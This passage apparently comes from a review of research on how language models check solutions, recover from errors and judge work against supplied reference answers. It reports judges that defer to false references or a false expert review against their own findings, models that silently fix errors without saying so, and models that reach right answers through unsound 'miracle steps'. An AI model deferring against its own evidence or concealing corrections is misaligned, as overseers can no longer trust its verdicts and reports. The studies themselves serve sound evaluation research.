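| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 51.0 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 53.5 | 88.5 |

The middle column shows results for a control that the paper calls a shuffled reference, in which the prompt includes a worked solution to a different problem. Any worked solution makes a prompt longer and more mathematical, and either change might help by itself. With the shuffled reference, recovery fell below the level with no solution, so the benefit must come from the content of the right solution.

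But the control prompt still introduced the text as a solution to the current problem, which may have misled the models. The gap of 33 to 37.5 points between the last two columns therefore overstates the benefit, and the gain of 22.5 to 26 points over showing the problem alone is a better measure. Even when shown no solution, the models recovered about half the time or more. Qiu and Agarwal had chosen problems that each model could solve in some attempts.

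A continuation counted as a recovery if it either repaired the error or abandoned it and then reached a valid solution. On the tank problem, solving the problem again would therefore count as a recovery, just as diagnosing and repairing the error would.

### Recognising the error

Qiu and Agarwal therefore asked the models directly whether the work so far was correct. They built 200 pairs of unfinished solutions for each model, in four steps:

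1. They took an attempt in which both judges had marked an error.
2. They cut it before the earlier mark, which gave a beginning, or prefix, with no marked error.
3. They cut the same attempt after the later mark, which gave a longer prefix that included the error.
4. They showed the model each prefix separately, with and without the worked solution, and told it to end with one of two verdicts: an error, or no visible error.

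The pairing prevents a model from scoring well by always giving the same verdict. A model that accepts every prefix, or rejects every prefix, is right about one prefix in each pair, so its average accuracy is 50%, but it never gets both right. Because both prefixes come from the same attempt at the same problem, the model also can't succeed by treating hard problems or untidy writing as signs of error.

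| Model | Valid prefixes accepted, without and with the solution (%) | Erroneous prefixes flagged, without and with (%) | Both right, without and with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.0, 65.0 | 23.0, 25.5 | 9.5, 13.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5, 82.0 | 14.5, 13.0 | 9.0, 6.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.0, 89.0 | 18.5, 16.5 | 14.0, 12.5 |

Seeing the correct solution made no reliable difference, at any model size, to how often the models judged both members of a pair correctly. With the solution, they did so in 6.5% to 13.0% of pairs, while tossing a coin for each verdict would succeed in 25%. They flagged 13.0% to 25.5% of the erroneous prefixes.

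The models' verdicts also depended little on the error. The 8B model accepted 89% of valid prefixes and flagged 16.5% of erroneous ones. If its two verdicts on a pair were independent, it would get both right in 0.89 × 0.165 = 14.7% of pairs. It got both right in 12.5%, and the other two models also fell below their rates calculated this way. The shortfalls are small, but they suggest that the models tended to give an attempt the same verdict before and after the error.

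In a smaller repetition, with 50 pairs per model from another set of competition problems, the models flagged more errors than in the larger test, up to 42% with the solution, but the solution again had no reliable effect on the pair score. Recovery rose from between 26% and 39% without the solution to above 92% with it, but the recovery test checked only the final answer, so a model could pass by copying.

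### Does recovery without recognition mean re-solving?

Qiu and Agarwal conclude that the teacher can use the solution to continue correctly "without necessarily diagnosing" the student's error. If the solution helped the 8B model recover by showing it the mistake, the model should also flag more mistakes. But with the solution, recovery rose by 25.5 points while the share of errors it flagged fell by 2 points. A model can recover by abandoning the student's work and following the supplied solution to the end.

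Qiu and Agarwal counted a reply as wrong if it was unreadable, meaning it did not contain exactly one of the two prescribed verdicts. This could understate how often the models detect errors, but it hardly matters for the 8B model. Only 12 of its 400 replies with the correct solution were unreadable, and even if all 12 would have correctly flagged an error, its detection rate would rise only from 16.5% to 22.5%. The same assumption would raise the 1.7B model's rate from 25.5% to 68%, so its true ability is very uncertain. But unreadable replies were about as common without the correct solution as with it, so they don't readily explain why the solution made so little difference.

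A more serious objection is that the gap between recovery and recognition appeared even when the models had no solution to follow. Given only the problem, the 8B model recovered in 63% of continuations but flagged only 18.5% of erroneous prefixes. It may have solved the problem afresh in those cases too, or the verdict test may miss errors that the model would have detected while working. The models were instructed not to solve the full problem in that test, which discourages a legitimate way of finding a mistake: working out the right value and comparing. The two tests also used different sets of prefixes, so the results don't show that a model recovered from the same errors it failed to flag.

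The models' complete answers suggest that they reach the right answer in several ways when given the correct solution. On the problem set used for the recovery test, GPT-5.6-Sol classified 40 cases in which seeing the solution had turned a wrong answer into a right one. It labelled 14 as local repairs, which kept the original approach and fixed part of it, nine as switches to a different approach, and only four as close reproductions of the supplied solution. The models answered each problem from the start instead of continuing from an error, so these cases show how models use a solution more clearly than how they recover from a mistake.

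### Recovering without saying so

The verdict test also assumes that a model which has noticed an error will report it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted an arithmetic error at the start of a model's reasoning and let it continue. They found many cases where the final answer was right although the written reasoning was wrong. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, of which she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The planted step was 3 + 4 = 6. The model's reasoning then found that 10 eggs were left and concluded that she earned $20. But in its final answer, the model wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct $18, without mentioning the change.

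Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, corrected the error silently on 55% to 78% of the GSM8K problems and openly on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, one of the models in Qiu and Agarwal's tests, corrected it silently on 20% and openly on 43%.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They took correct solutions to GSM8K problems, changed a number or an operation in one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error 94.5% of the time, explicitly corrected the error 1.6% of the time and followed it to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks, it followed the planted error 40.9% of the time. How many recoveries count as silent or explicit depends heavily on the instructions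 given to the model that classifies the cases, but the share of errors followed does not.

Phan and colleagues infer from silent recovery that models have a hidden ability to detect errors, while Jia and Mu conclude that on easy problems the model ignores its written reasoning. In their view, the model gets the right answer because the false step never affected its calculation, which would make silent recovery much closer to solving the problem again than to finding the mistake.

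Phan and colleagues tried to rule out re-solving by hiding the question and giving the model only the faulty reasoning. The two larger R1 models still recovered silently in 62% and 67% of cases. But in the example they print, the faulty reasoning mentions the three eggs, the four eggs and the 16, so the model could redo the sum without the question. It could write 3 + 4 = 7 in a fresh summary without noticing that an earlier line had 6. In a separate test, with the question visible, silent recovery remained common on newly written problems, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain it.

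Their better evidence for a hidden signal comes from the models' internal activity. They calculated the average difference between a model's activity during silent recoveries and its activity when it summarised correct reasoning. In a separate test, the model had to name the first false step in a solution. Adding the difference to its activity during this test raised accuracy by 1.8 to 2.5 points, and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.2 points. Whatever happens during silent recovery therefore has some connection with finding errors, though the effect is small.

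Silent recovery is much rarer when the error is the model's own. In GSM8K runs with no planted error, R1-8B's reasoning ended at a wrong answer for 17.5% of problems, and its final answer was right in only about one in nine of those cases. The other models did no better. This makes sense if silent recovery is mostly recalculation, since a model can easily redo 3 + 4 but will often repeat a mistake that comes from misunderstanding the problem. The errors in Qiu and Agarwal's tests were the models' own, so the high recovery rates for planted errors probably don't apply to those tests.

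However, a model's failure to mention an error is poor evidence that it lacks information. *SecondChance* (2026) tested whether AI agents recover from errors in tasks such as changing the settings on a customer's phone line. Without a plan to work from, all but one of the models mentioned the error to the user in at most 6% of runs, even when the researchers had told them where it was. Models that acknowledge an error also don't always correct it. With a plan, one small open model acknowledged the error in 61% of its runs but corrected it in none.

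Other evidence does point to a real weakness in noticing errors. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) studied four open models, three of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It attributes their failure to correct themselves mainly to poor monitoring while they write. It also relied on what the models stated, in this case their confidence as a percentage.

Qiu and Agarwal tested whether the correct solution helps a model detect errors that it doesn't report. They had a model write four possible continuations from just before a known error, then picked the one whose likelihood rose most when the model was given the solution. If the solution helped the model identify a sound continuation, the chosen continuations should have led to right answers more often than those the model preferred without it. They did so reliably only for the 1.7B model, where success rose from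 57.4% to 63.1%. For the two larger models, the difference was about one percentage point or less, so there is little sign that they detected errors they didn't report.

A more direct test would show the model the correct solution and have it continue from both prefixes in a pair. A model that finds the mistake should build on the valid prefix and change course only after the erroneous one. A model that solves the problem again would be about as likely to discard either prefix.

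## Does the verdict follow the reasoning or the supplied answer?

A model that has the reference answer can judge a solution by its reasoning or by whether its final answer matches the reference. Both methods usually give the same verdict, but they differ when faulty reasoning reaches the right answer, as in "12 minutes, plus 8 for the inflow".

Yeadon and colleagues separated the influence of the reasoning from that of the reference answer in two ways. They collected faulty solutions that end at the right answer, and they changed the reference answer while leaving the solution alone. In the second experiment, which gave the clearer result, models often reversed their verdict on the same reasoning when the reference answer changed.

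### How the solutions got their labels

The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. Yeadon and colleagues kept the physics questions that need several steps of reasoning and have one exact answer, and dropped the ill-posed ones, which left 79. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question in numbered steps, giving 237 solutions with no deliberately planted errors.

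Each solution has two labels, one for whether the final answer is correct and one for the first false step, if there is one. A step is false if it makes a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier steps. The first such step gets the label even if the solution later corrects it or never uses it. Leaving out a proof isn't an error, and neither is trying an approach and abandoning it, but a wrong calculation made while trying the approach is.

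Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237 and defended its labels against GPT-5.5 before giving a final verdict. The lead author then settled disagreements between the physicists and Claude without seeing who had proposed which label. For the solutions both had labelled, they agreed on the final answer in 95.6% of cases and on whether there was an error in 79.3%. When both named a first false step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time, so the labels for that step are the least certain.

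The labels mark 130 solutions as sound, all with right answers, and 107 as faulty, of which 83 have wrong answers and 24 have right answers.

Eight models, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, then checked the solutions under five main conditions:

- No answer: the model sees only the problem and the solution.
- Unverified answer: it also sees the reference answer, with a warning that this may be wrong.
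- Certified answer: it sees the reference answer as "known correct", with a warning that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.
- Revealed answer: it sees its own verdict from the first condition, then the certified answer, and may revise.
- Plain reconsideration: it sees its own earlier verdict and may revise, but gets no answer. This measures how often a model changes its mind simply because someone asks again.

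### What a certified answer improves

The table shows averages over the eight models. Balanced accuracy is again the average of two shares, the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed. The last column gives the share of the 107 faulty solutions for which a model named exactly the right step.

| Condition | Balanced accuracy | First false step located (%) |
|---|---|---|
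| No answer | 0.637 | 26.1 |
| Unverified answer | 0.712 | 29.1 |
| Certified answer | 0.796 | 37.9 |
| Revealed answer | 0.783 | 41.8 |

A rise from 0.637 to 0.796 looks like much better checking. But the models' average is still below the score of the rule that only compares final answers, which catches 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and passes every sound one:

(83/107 + 130/130) / 2 = (0.776 + 1) / 2 = 0.888.

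The rule's score depends only on w, the share of faulty solutions that end at a wrong answer. The score is (w + 1)/2, which is 1 when every error changes the answer and 0.5 when none does. A test in which most errors change the answer will therefore give a high score to any model that compares last lines.

With the certified answer, models flagged on average 29.9 percentage points more of the faulty solutions with wrong answers, and each model flagged between 85.5% and 98.8% of them. Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2%, close to Fable 5's 98.8%, although its balanced accuracy without the answer was 0.528, barely above guessing, compared with Fable 5's 0.844. A weak model can nearly match a strong one on these solutions by noticing that the solution's answer differs from the certified one.

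When given the certified answer, the models flagged an average of about 44% of the 24 faulty solutions with right answers, down from about 52% without it. The 95% confidence interval for this change of −8.3 points runs from −19.6 to +3.0, so the certified answer may have done no harm, but any benefit was probably small. Balanced accuracy across all solutions with right answers hardly moved, from 0.586 to 0.597, because the models passed more of the sound solutions but also more of the faulty ones.

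Revealing the answer after a first verdict had similarly uneven effects. On average, models then flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had passed, but only 18.0% of the faulty right-answer solutions they had passed. They also withdrew more of their earlier flags than when they reconsidered without seeing the answer. The withdrawal rate was 41.4 percentage points higher for mistaken flags on sound solutions and 18.9 points higher for correct flags on faulty solutions with right answers. Models that checked better without an answer tended to be more selective about which flags they withdrew. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly withdrew mistaken flags, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B withdrew correct and mistaken flags at about the same rate.

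Localisation is the best evidence that the answer also helps models examine the reasoning. Part of the rise from 26.1% to 37.9% is luck, since a model that flags more solutions will hit the right step more often by accident. Yeadon and colleagues correct for this with a skill score,

(L − C) / (1 − C),

where L is the share of errors located exactly and C is the share expected if the model flagged the same solutions but chose the steps at random. The score rises from 0.199 to 0.306, so luck doesn't explain the improvement. Nor do doubtful labels. On 19 solutions where the physicists, the AI debate and the final label all named the same step, exact localisation rose from 38.2% to 63.2%.

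The certified answer helped models locate mistakes much less than it helped them detect that a solution was wrong. Among the faulty solutions for which they named any step, models named the right one in about 42% without an answer and about 45% with the certified answer. Flags placed after the first false step rose from 20.9% to 34.7% of all faulty solutions. On the tank problem, a model that starts from the mismatch between 12 and 20 might look first at the division that produced 12 and blame step 2, although the mistake is in step 1. Yeadon and colleagues think the late flags fit this kind of working backwards, but their data don't establish it. The extra solutions flagged may instead contain errors that are harder to locate.

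### Changing only the supplied answer

The comparison so far is between different solutions, and errors that change the answer may be easier to see for other reasons. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that used each solution as its own control. They kept the prompt with the certified answer and replaced only that answer, in one of two ways.

For 82 of the faulty solutions with wrong answers, they supplied the solution's own wrong answer as the certified one. On the tank problem, this would mean telling the model that the correct answer is 12 and asking it to check the solution that adds the leak to the inflow. For 50 sound solutions, they supplied a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. On the tank problem, this would mean showing the model the correct subtraction, 8 − 2 = 6, and the correct result, 20, but telling it that the answer is 12.

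The table shows the results for the seven models in this experiment, with changes in percentage points. The experiment excluded Kimi K3 because its makers don't let users change a setting that adds randomness to its replies.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, no answer | Matching false answer, against the true answer | Matching false answer, against no answer | Conflicting false answer, against the true answer |
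|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.525 | −19.5 | −18.3 | +20.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.528 | −56.1 | −23.2 | +45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.540 | −74.4 | −24.4 | +72.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.595 | −81.5 | −58.5 | +66.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.632 | −79.3 | −26.8 | +72.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.795 | −72.0 | −57.3 | +63.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.844 | −78.7 | −64.1 | +65.8 |

On average, the models flagged a faulty solution 65.9 points less often when given a false answer that matched it than when given the true answer. They also flagged it 38.9 points less often than when given no answer, so they did worse than if they had only read the solution. When a false answer conflicted with a sound solution, they flagged the solution 58.0 points more often.

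Even the strongest models flagged far fewer faulty solutions when they were given a matching false answer. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% without an answer and 19.2% with the false one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84.1% to 26.8%. Both ended below Qwen2.5-72B's 36.6%, the lowest rate among the other five models without an answer. DeepSeek's rate changed least, but only because it flagged nearly every solution, including more than 90% of the sound ones when it saw no answer.

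Models also passed wrong solutions whose errors they had previously found. In 177 cases, a model that saw no answer identified the exact step where the solution went wrong. With the true answer in the prompt, the model passed the same solution in only 2 of those cases. With the matching false answer, it did so in 98 (55.4%). The models didn't see their earlier verdicts, so they weren't retracting them, but the 2 cases show that repeating the check with the true answer added rarely leads a model to pass a solution it had diagnosed correctly.

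The conflicting answer produced 199 new flags on sound solutions, and 165 of them (82.9%) identified a step before the conclusion as false, although the labels show no false step. The prompt partly explains this, because it asked for the number of the first false step and a reason, so a model that treated the supplied answer as correct had to place the error somewhere. In a ten-step solution, a step chosen at random would come before the last one 90% of the time. Still, anyone reading the output would see a specific error attributed to a correct step, in the same form as a real diagnosis.

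*Judges Follow the Reference* reports a similar experiment on a different task, in which four models judged the values that AI agents put into calls to other software, such as a date or a vehicle ID. Each judge was given a short reference text stating the expected value and where it came from, and the researchers replaced only the value in that text. On two benchmarks whose wrong values came from real models, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points and acceptance of wrong ones rose by 20 to 58. On a third, whose wrong values the researchers generated by a fixed rule, acceptance of wrong values rose by at most 20 points, so the judges didn't accept everything that matched. This task has hardly any argument to check, so following the reference is more understandable here than with a ten-step derivation.

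### When trusting the answer is reasonable

One could object that the models acted sensibly, since a match with a trusted answer is evidence that a solution is sound. If the reference is reliable, 24 of the 107 faulty solutions and all 130 sound ones match it, so by Bayes' rule a match multiplies the odds that a solution is faulty by 24/107, or about 0.22.

Suppose a model reads a solution and thinks there is a 70% chance of an error. The odds of an error are 7 to 3, and a match with the reference answer lowers them to about 0.52 to 1, a probability of 34%, so the model should now pass the solution. If it was 90% sure of an error, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to about 2 to 1, a probability of 67%, and it should still flag the solution. A match should therefore clear a flagged solution only if the model's initial probability of an error was below about 82%.

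This calculation treats all errors alike, but even a firm diagnosis is open to doubt when the mistake should have changed the answer and the answer still matches the reference. The model must then doubt either its diagnosis or the reference, and the prompt told it not to doubt the reference. The swap therefore shows that much of what looks like checking the reasoning is a conclusion drawn from the answer, but not that the models reasoned badly from what they were told. Anyone testing whether a model can check reasoning has to subtract the part that comes from the answer.

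Relying on a reference answer can also mislead a checker when no researcher has planted an error. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 physics questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. They kept 79 of the questions and corrected the reference for 14 of those. If a model makes the same mistake as the answer key, the checker receives a wrong solution and a false answer that matches it. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, false reference solutions led models to mark correct physics as wrong.

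Models sometimes defer to a supplied verdict even when they have better evidence of their own. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task, and that can inspect the agent's files, run its code or query its database. The researchers told each judge, falsely, that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge had otherwise got right. In one example, the judge confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, as the task required, but still failed the agent.

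Another model compared the runs with and without the false review to identify what had changed. For the two Claude judges, it attributed 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals to what Brown and colleagues call over-trust, where the judge investigates, states the right conclusion and then defers to the expert. This is harder to defend than deferring on a hard physics derivation, because the judge could see the finished work. More capable judges weren't reliably safer here either. The Claude judges changed their verdicts more often when they investigated longer, although hard cases may cause both the extra work and the reversals.

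### How a solution can be wrong and end right

The swap experiment used errors that had led to wrong answers. The main worry is a right answer that hides a bad argument. The 24 faulty solutions with right answers come closer to testing this, but they are weak evidence. The lead author had to settle which step was the first false one in 16 of them, and the labellers knew the reference answer, so they may have missed subtle errors in solutions that matched it.

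Most of the 24 errors also did little harm. Yeadon and colleagues sorted them by the part each error played in the solution:

- Eight were in a line of thought that the solution dropped, or the solution repaired them before its conclusion.
- Seven were in side remarks that the question didn't need.
- Seven were mistakes in calculation that didn't change the requested result. In one, the same wrong factor appeared twice and multiplied to 1.
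- Two were failures in the argument that was supposed to support the answer.

A model that passes a solution with a repaired slip fails the task as the researchers defined it, but a physicist might well pass the solution too. Only the last two solutions reach the right answer without a valid argument. In one, the problem is whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute to the bridge. The solution gives the correct answer, "down", but justifies it by the decrease in amplitude, which is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. Models flagged these two solutions less often when given the certified answer, but two solutions are too few to support a general claim.

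Lucky right answers seem to be more common in weaker models. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained only on whether its final answers were correct. They sorted its unsound solutions that had right answers. In 15, the errors didn't affect the result, but 22 relied on numerical coincidences and 21 contained "miracle steps", in which the right expression appears suddenly after a broken derivation. Their example of a coincidence is cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Another 34 solutions used an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Under their own rules, Yeadon and colleagues would excuse many of those 34 as incomplete justification.

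Mang and colleagues made the small model answer without reasoning and listed its 64 most likely answers. The list included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of the other problems in the sample. They infer that the model had often memorised the answer and jumped to it when its derivation failed. On 32 questions chosen because the small model only ever got them right through unsound reasoning, GPT-5 reached 4 of its 29 right answers through unsound reasoning, and o4-mini reached 12 of its 25 that way.

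Human students also reach right answers by wrong rules, and tutors have more reason to care when they do. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, used 20,964 answers from a mathematics platform, each with the student's explanation and an expert's label. They illustrate the problem with a student who works out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign "since there are negatives". This gives −3, which is right. The same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the right answer is 3, so the changed-numbers test from the tank problem exposes the mistake here.

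Only 343 student responses, or 1.6%, combined a right answer with a misconception, and two questions accounted for 71% of them. The researchers set aside 61 of these responses for testing. Gemini 3 Flash detected the misconception in 84% of them, and T5-small, a small model trained for the task, did so in 57%. When the student's answer was wrong, Gemini detected 90.6% of misconceptions, so a right answer lowered its detection rate by only about 7 points. T5-small detected 98.1% in the wrong-answer cases, so it had evidently learned to rely on the answer. In a separate check on model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems, Gemini found errors in 83% of faulty solutions with right answers and 93.5% of those with wrong ones.

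These results are much better than the 52% that Yeadon and colleagues' models averaged without a supplied answer, probably in part because school subtraction is easier to check than research-level physics and a misconception matters more to the solution than a repaired slip. But these misconceptions are rare, which makes even good detection hard to use. Imran and Bulathwela estimate that, at the natural rate, Gemini would raise about four false alarms for every misconception it caught. Llama 3.1 8B matched Gemini's detection rate but also faulted nearly half of the sound explanations.

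Imran and Bulathwela recommend that question writers check whether a common wrong rule gives the right answer and, if so, change the numbers. They also report early signs that giving a model a mark scheme that shows the expected reasoning helps it catch these cases. This is plausible because a student's explanation can differ from the expected reasoning even when the two answers agree.

### When nobody supplies the answer

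A strong model can work out the answer itself, so withholding the reference doesn't remove the answer's influence. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this using mathematics solutions with correct final answers but deliberately damaged reasoning. They shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, replaced the argument with a circular one, or removed from the question a fact that the solution relies on. Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 means entirely correct with no flaws in the reasoning.

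All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. When the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong, they graded at least 90.5% of solutions correctly. On the damaged solutions, accuracy ranged from 25.2% for o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5, with GPT-5 at 51.6%. In many written evaluations, the model first solved the problem, found that the answers matched, and then overlooked or excused the flaw.

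Some of these failures are debatable. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The damaged solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that there are 20 trucks, and GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. Sun and colleagues object that the model credited the solution with an equation that doesn't appear in it. But the solution describes 20 as the value which, "when doubled to represent cars, completes the set of 60", which is close to stating the equation in words. Models did worst on solutions with a missing step. Yeadon and colleagues' rules wouldn't necessarily count these as faulty, though Sun and colleagues told the models to penalise them.

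People had trouble with missing steps too. Sun and colleagues recruited 195 adults, who solved 80.8% of a set of grade-school problems and graded 74.5% of the damaged solutions correctly, but did little better than chance when a step was missing. That gap of about 6 points is far smaller than the gap for most of the models. However, the models were also given harder problems, on which they graded less accurately, so the comparison somewhat favors the people.

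To test whether the right answer was causing the approvals, Sun and colleagues took damaged solutions that four open models had wrongly approved and added 1 to the final answer. The models then rejected between 50.5% (Qwen3-4B) and 87.3% (Qwen3-235B) of them. The reasoning before the answer was the same, so many of the approvals had depended on the answer being right. The models may still have missed the original flaw when they rejected a solution, since a wrong final answer is reason enough to reject it. In the solutions they still approved, they missed both the flaw and the wrong answer.

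Models may also check whether the answer agrees with the steps above it, without checking whether either is right. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) examined a published measure of reasoning that counts a solution as a success only if its answer is correct and a judge model approves its reasoning. They took 720 solutions with right answers and made four edited copies of each. The table gives the percentage that each of three judges accepted. R1-distill is the judge that the measure's inventors used.

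| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed in the middle of the reasoning | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Final answer changed, reasoning unedited | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Final answer changed everywhere it appears | 25 | 54 | 62 |

In the fourth kind of copy, the researchers deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and kept the answer. This lowered acceptance by 3 to 8 points. Changing a number in the middle made no measurable difference. Changing only the final answer cut acceptance by 75 points for V4-Flash and 64 for Qwen3.6.

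The copies in the last row contain more wrong numbers than those in the row above, so a judge that followed the mathematics shouldn't accept them more often. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did, presumably because the wrong answer now agreed with the reasoning. R1-distill didn't show this effect, but it accepted most wrong answers anyway.

A judge might reasonably dismiss one out-of-place number as a typo, especially if later steps don't use it. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether later steps do. That would explain the second row, but not the order of the last two rows.

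Judges don't ignore the reasoning altogether, though. Among solutions with correct answers, Qwen3.6 approved 94.8% of those by newer models but only 61.6% of those by older ones, so it must have been responding to something other than the final answer in the older models' work. Nobody had labelled the steps, so we don't know whether it found real errors.

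## What do models do when the reference itself is wrong?

When a reference is false, a model can follow it or rely on its own knowledge. In the swap experiment on very hard physics, models mostly followed the false answer, but strong models got about a third of those problems wrong. On easier questions, some models follow a false reference and some override it. Others reject both the true answer, because it doesn't match the reference, and the answer that matches it, because it isn't true.

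### Marking physics with a false solution

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 physics questions: 350 from GCSE papers, 370 from A-level papers and 431 from university textbooks. There was one answer per question, and the models' marks were compared with the majority vote of three human markers. Each model marked every answer without a reference solution, with the true solution and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by altering the true ones in simple ways, such as doubling the main number, changing it by a factor of ten or flipping its sign.

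The table gives each model's mean error as a share of the available marks.

| Model | No solution | True solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |

For comparison, individual human markers differed from the majority by 0.051 on average. Every model did better with the true solution than with no solution, and worse with the false one.

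These averages understate the harm to right answers. A wrong answer usually differs from the false solution too, so a model that only compares the two will still rightly mark it down. On the 652 answers that the human markers gave full marks, the models' mean error is the share of marks they wrongly took away. It was about 0.04 to 0.12 with no solution or the true one, and about 0.29 to 0.60 with the false one. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers considered fully correct.

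With the false solution, the models still ranked the answers in partly the same order as the human markers. Rank correlation with the human marks (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.72 to 0.85 with no solution and 0.59 to 0.74 with the false one. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that models can still tell good answers from bad while following a false solution. But a marker that gave credit only for matching the false solution would give nearly every answer zero, leaving almost no order to measure. The models kept some of the order because they still gave marks to many right answers, either by overriding the solution or by crediting correct working. Each answer was to a different question, so the result doesn't show that the models would rank several students fairly on the same question.

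The models were also partly following their instructions, which were to mark by comparing the response with the supplied solution and to be strict. The prompt allowed credit for a correct alternative method but did not cover errors in the solution itself. The models also had to return a mark without writing any reasoning, which gave them little chance to check a calculation. When DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoned step by step first, its error with the false solution fell from 0.369 to 0.253. A DeepSeek model trained to reason before answering did no better than the original, with an error of 0.391. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that it may have used its longer reasoning to compare the answer with the solution instead of checking the physics.

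### Rejecting an answer that matches the reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied the opposite problem, in which a judge's own knowledge interferes with its use of the reference. They used short factual questions from four public datasets. Each question had a true and a false reference, and a one-sentence answer matching each. A judge saw all four combinations and had to accept an answer if it agreed with the reference in the prompt and reject it otherwise. Some false references were taken at random from other questions with the same type of answer, such as a person or a number. Others were plausible wrong answers written by GPT-5.

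One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The false reference is "Bing Russell", an American actor, and the answer to be judged also names him. Under the rules, the judge should accept the answer, but it rejected it after reasoning that the reference was incorrect and that the enemy was Shere Khan.

Lee and colleagues tested thirteen models as judges. On SciQ, a set of science questions, random false references lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets, although Lee and colleagues say that all the judges show substantial drops.

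The next table separates the two kinds of mistake a judge can make when given a random false reference on SciQ. A judge that always followed the reference would score 100 in both columns, and a judge that used only its own correct knowledge would score 0.

| Judge | True answers rejected (%) | Matching false answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.8 | 98.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 14.0 |
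| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.1 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 24.0 | 92.7 |

When the reference was wrong, GPT-4o rejected most true answers that conflicted with it, so it didn't simply ignore the reference. It accepted almost no answers, as if an answer had to be both true and a match for the reference. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B usually accepted an answer that was either true or a match.

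Several results suggest that the judges' knowledge causes the problem. A judge's accuracy barely changed when the false reference was its own wrong answer to the question. False references that named famous people lowered accuracy more than those that named obscure people. Judges also followed false references more readily on facts that change quickly, where their knowledge is more likely to be out of date.

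Changing the prompt helped only partly. With random false references on SciQ, GPT-4o lost 48.7 points under the standard prompt and 34.1 when told to rely only on the reference. Worked examples made almost no difference, and step-by-step reasoning increased the loss to 66.2 points. But with plausible false references, reasoning reduced the loss from 22.0 points to 17.8, and a majority vote over several rounds of reasoning reduced it to 11.8. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning about a random false reference had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and in all 50 the model explicitly overrode the reference with its own knowledge.

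### How both results can hold

The two experiments mostly measure different mistakes. In the physics experiment, right answers lost marks because they conflicted with a false solution. In the factual experiment, the largest losses came from judges rejecting false answers that matched a false reference. GPT-4o made both mistakes on SciQ, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the other.

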